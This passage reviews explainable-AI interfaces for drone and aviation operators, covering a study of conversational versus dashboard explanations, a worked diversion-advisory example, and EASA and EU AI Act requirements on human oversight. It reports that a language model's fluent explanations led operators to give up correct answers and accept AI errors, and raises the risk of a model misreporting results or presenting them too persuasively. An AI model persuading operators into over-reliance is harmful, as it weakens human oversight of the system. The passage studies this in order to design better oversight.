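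A conversational interface lets operators ask for information an explanation leaves out, so the designer doesn't have to guess which questions matter. In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) tested this with alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. They divided 57 people with some knowledge of AI into three equal groups. Each person reviewed the same 20 alerts, 14 of which the AI had judged correctly. One group saw only the AI's verdict, another could explore explanations on a dashboard, and the third could ask a language model about the same underlying explanations.

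| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Someone who accepted every verdict would have been right 70 percent of the time. The dashboard group did a little better than this, and the conversation group did barely better. People were more accurate with either kind of explanation than with the verdict alone, but mainly because the explanations made them agree more often with an AI that was usually right. People who started with the right answer and saw a wrong verdict nearly always gave up their answer after a conversation.

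But they rated the conversation slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 against 3.90). Nguyen and colleagues suspect that fluent answers made people less likely to look at the evidence. The statistical tests compared all three groups at once, and with 19 people in each, the three-point difference in accuracy between the dashboard and the conversation could easily be due to chance.

Smaller studies favor conversation, but they aren't conclusive. In *Explainability Assistant* (2026), three experts each answered five questions per interface about a model of energy consumption. Together they got 14 of 15 right (93 percent) with a dashboard and all 15 with a conversational assistant.

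Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, tried a version of the same assistant with five people who had healthcare backgrounds. The participants did not clearly prefer either the assistant or the dashboard. The assistant was easier to start using, while the dashboard showed the model's general behaviour and the individual patient together. All three interviewees wanted a tool that combined the two interfaces.

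Unusually, the language model in this study's assistant chooses which explanation method to run but never receives the results, which appear in a format the designers wrote in advance. They did this to keep patient data away from outside companies, but it also prevents the model from misreporting a result or presenting it too persuasively. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the language model wrote the summaries. Nobody has tested whether fixed formats would reduce the over-reliance seen there, but it would be a simple change to try.

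An operator with only a few seconds has no time to type a question and read the reply. Conversation is better suited to reviewing a flight afterwards, which is closer to what Nguyen and colleagues tested.

### The drone's advisory in three forms

A system can explain the same decision with a rule trace, a sentence or a gauge. In each of these examples, the drone has 25 percent charge and faces a 20-knot headwind. "Energy margin" means the battery percentage minus the headwind in knots, and the drone diverts when this margin is below 10.

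The rule trace reads:

1. Facts: battery 25 percent, headwind 20 knots, alternate site open.
2. Energy margin: 25 − 20 = 5.
3. Rule fired: divert if the energy margin is below 10 and the alternate site is open.
4. Conclusion: divert.

The contrastive sentence is "Diverting: energy margin 5, needs 10; would continue at headwind 15."

The gauge is a horizontal bar showing the battery charge, filled to 25 percent. A vertical line at 30 percent marks the charge needed to reach the destination, and the gap between the filled part and the line is red. Each extra knot of headwind moves the line one percentage point to the right. If the wind reading could be wrong by 2 knots, a shaded band from 28 to 32 percent replaces the line. The whole band is beyond the filled part, so this uncertainty would not change the decision.

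The forms differ in what they let the operator check. The reading times below are estimates. The text estimates assume about four words a second, and the gauge estimate assumes an operator who uses the gauge every day.

| Form | Reading time | Wrong wind reading | Wrong battery reading | Wrong threshold in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule trace | 8 seconds | Visible, but needs arithmetic | Visible | Visible |
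| Sentence | 3 seconds | Visible from one comparison | Hidden | Visible |
| Gauge | 1 to 2 seconds | Hidden | Visible | Hard to see |

Suppose the wind sensor reads 20 knots but a weather report gives 12. With the trace, the operator has to notice the difference and calculate a new margin, 25 − 12 = 13, to see that the drone could continue. With the sentence, the operator only has to notice that 12 is less than 15. The gauge shows the charge needed but not the wind speed used to calculate it, so the operator has nothing to compare with the report.

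However, the sentence leaves out the battery level, so the operator can't spot a faulty battery reading or see that "headwind 15" applies only at 25 percent charge. "Energy margin" is also a newly defined term, and such terms slowed people down in the experiments by Lage and colleagues. Operators would learn it in training, but a plainer version avoids the problem: "Diverting: 25 percent available, 30 needed at 20 knots; would continue at 15 or less." This version takes about four seconds to read and shows both the battery and wind readings.

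A display could put this sentence beside the gauge, so that the operator could see the size of the shortfall at a glance and then use the sentence to check the wind. Hein and colleagues also recommend testing text and graphics together, since earlier studies suggest that people may understand a combination better than either alone. The message should also include the landing site, because neither the sentence nor the gauge shows where the drone is going.

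### When to explain

Controllers do not want an explanation for every recommendation. Cartocci and colleagues cite earlier work that found explanations are most valuable when a controller disagrees with the AI or has to document a decision. When the AI does what the controller expected, an explanation is often unnecessary and may distract. The controllers in their own study thought heatmaps would be more useful for training and planning than during live operations.

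How much an explanation should contain also depends on the operator's job. Cartocci and colleagues argue that tower controllers, who handle take-offs and landings, need extremely concise explanations that they can act on immediately. Controllers who manage aircraft between airports work further ahead and have time to explore a heatmap.

One solution is to show a short message and provide the rest on request. This works when the operator is surprised, but an operator who wrongly agrees with the system has no reason to ask. In the earlier example of the stuck wind sensor, the mistaken recommendation to continue appeared to leave a comfortable margin of 8 points of charge. A message shown only for diversions or narrow margins would not have appeared, so the drone should always display the wind speed it is using.

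The drone can also explain a decision before making it. With 25 percent charge and a 12-knot headwind, it is right to continue, but it could already display "Will divert if headwind exceeds 15". The operator then has time to check the forecast and the landing site. If the wind rises to 20 knots, the operator already knows why the drone is diverting and can spend those few seconds checking whether anything else has changed.

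The full rule trace is most useful after landing, when an engineer or investigator has time to read it.

### European requirements

The aviation regulator EASA, as quoted by Cartocci and colleagues, defines explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results, "with the appropriate level of detail and with appropriate timing". Its 2024 guidance asks developers to match the detail to the task, the situation and the user's expertise. Users should be able to request more information when they need it, and an explanation should indicate how reliable the output is. Developers also have to show that the explanation is valid, so being short and plausible would not be enough.

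The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets more general requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that explains its output. Article 14 requires a design that allows effective human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A persuasive explanation that made operators accept more errors would make it harder to meet the requirement on automation bias.

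Neither article specifies whether an explanation should be a sentence, a rule or a picture, or how quickly a person should be able to read it. The articles don't apply directly to the cargo drone. For AI that serves as a safety component of unmanned aircraft, the Act leaves the detailed requirements to aviation law and requires the Commission to take Articles 13 and 14 into account when writing them. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly for this purpose.

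Under the original Act, these requirements would apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.
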